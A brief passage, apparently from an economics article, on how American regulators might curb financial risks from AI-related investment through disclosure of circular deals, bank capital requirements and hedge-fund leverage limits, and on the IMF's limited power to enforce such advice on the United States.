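American regulators could act closer to where the risks arise by requiring more disclosure of circular deals, raising capital requirements for banks' AI exposures or limiting hedge funds' borrowing. The IMF can recommend such steps in its regular reviews of the American economy, but it has little power to enforce them because the United States does not need to borrow from it.
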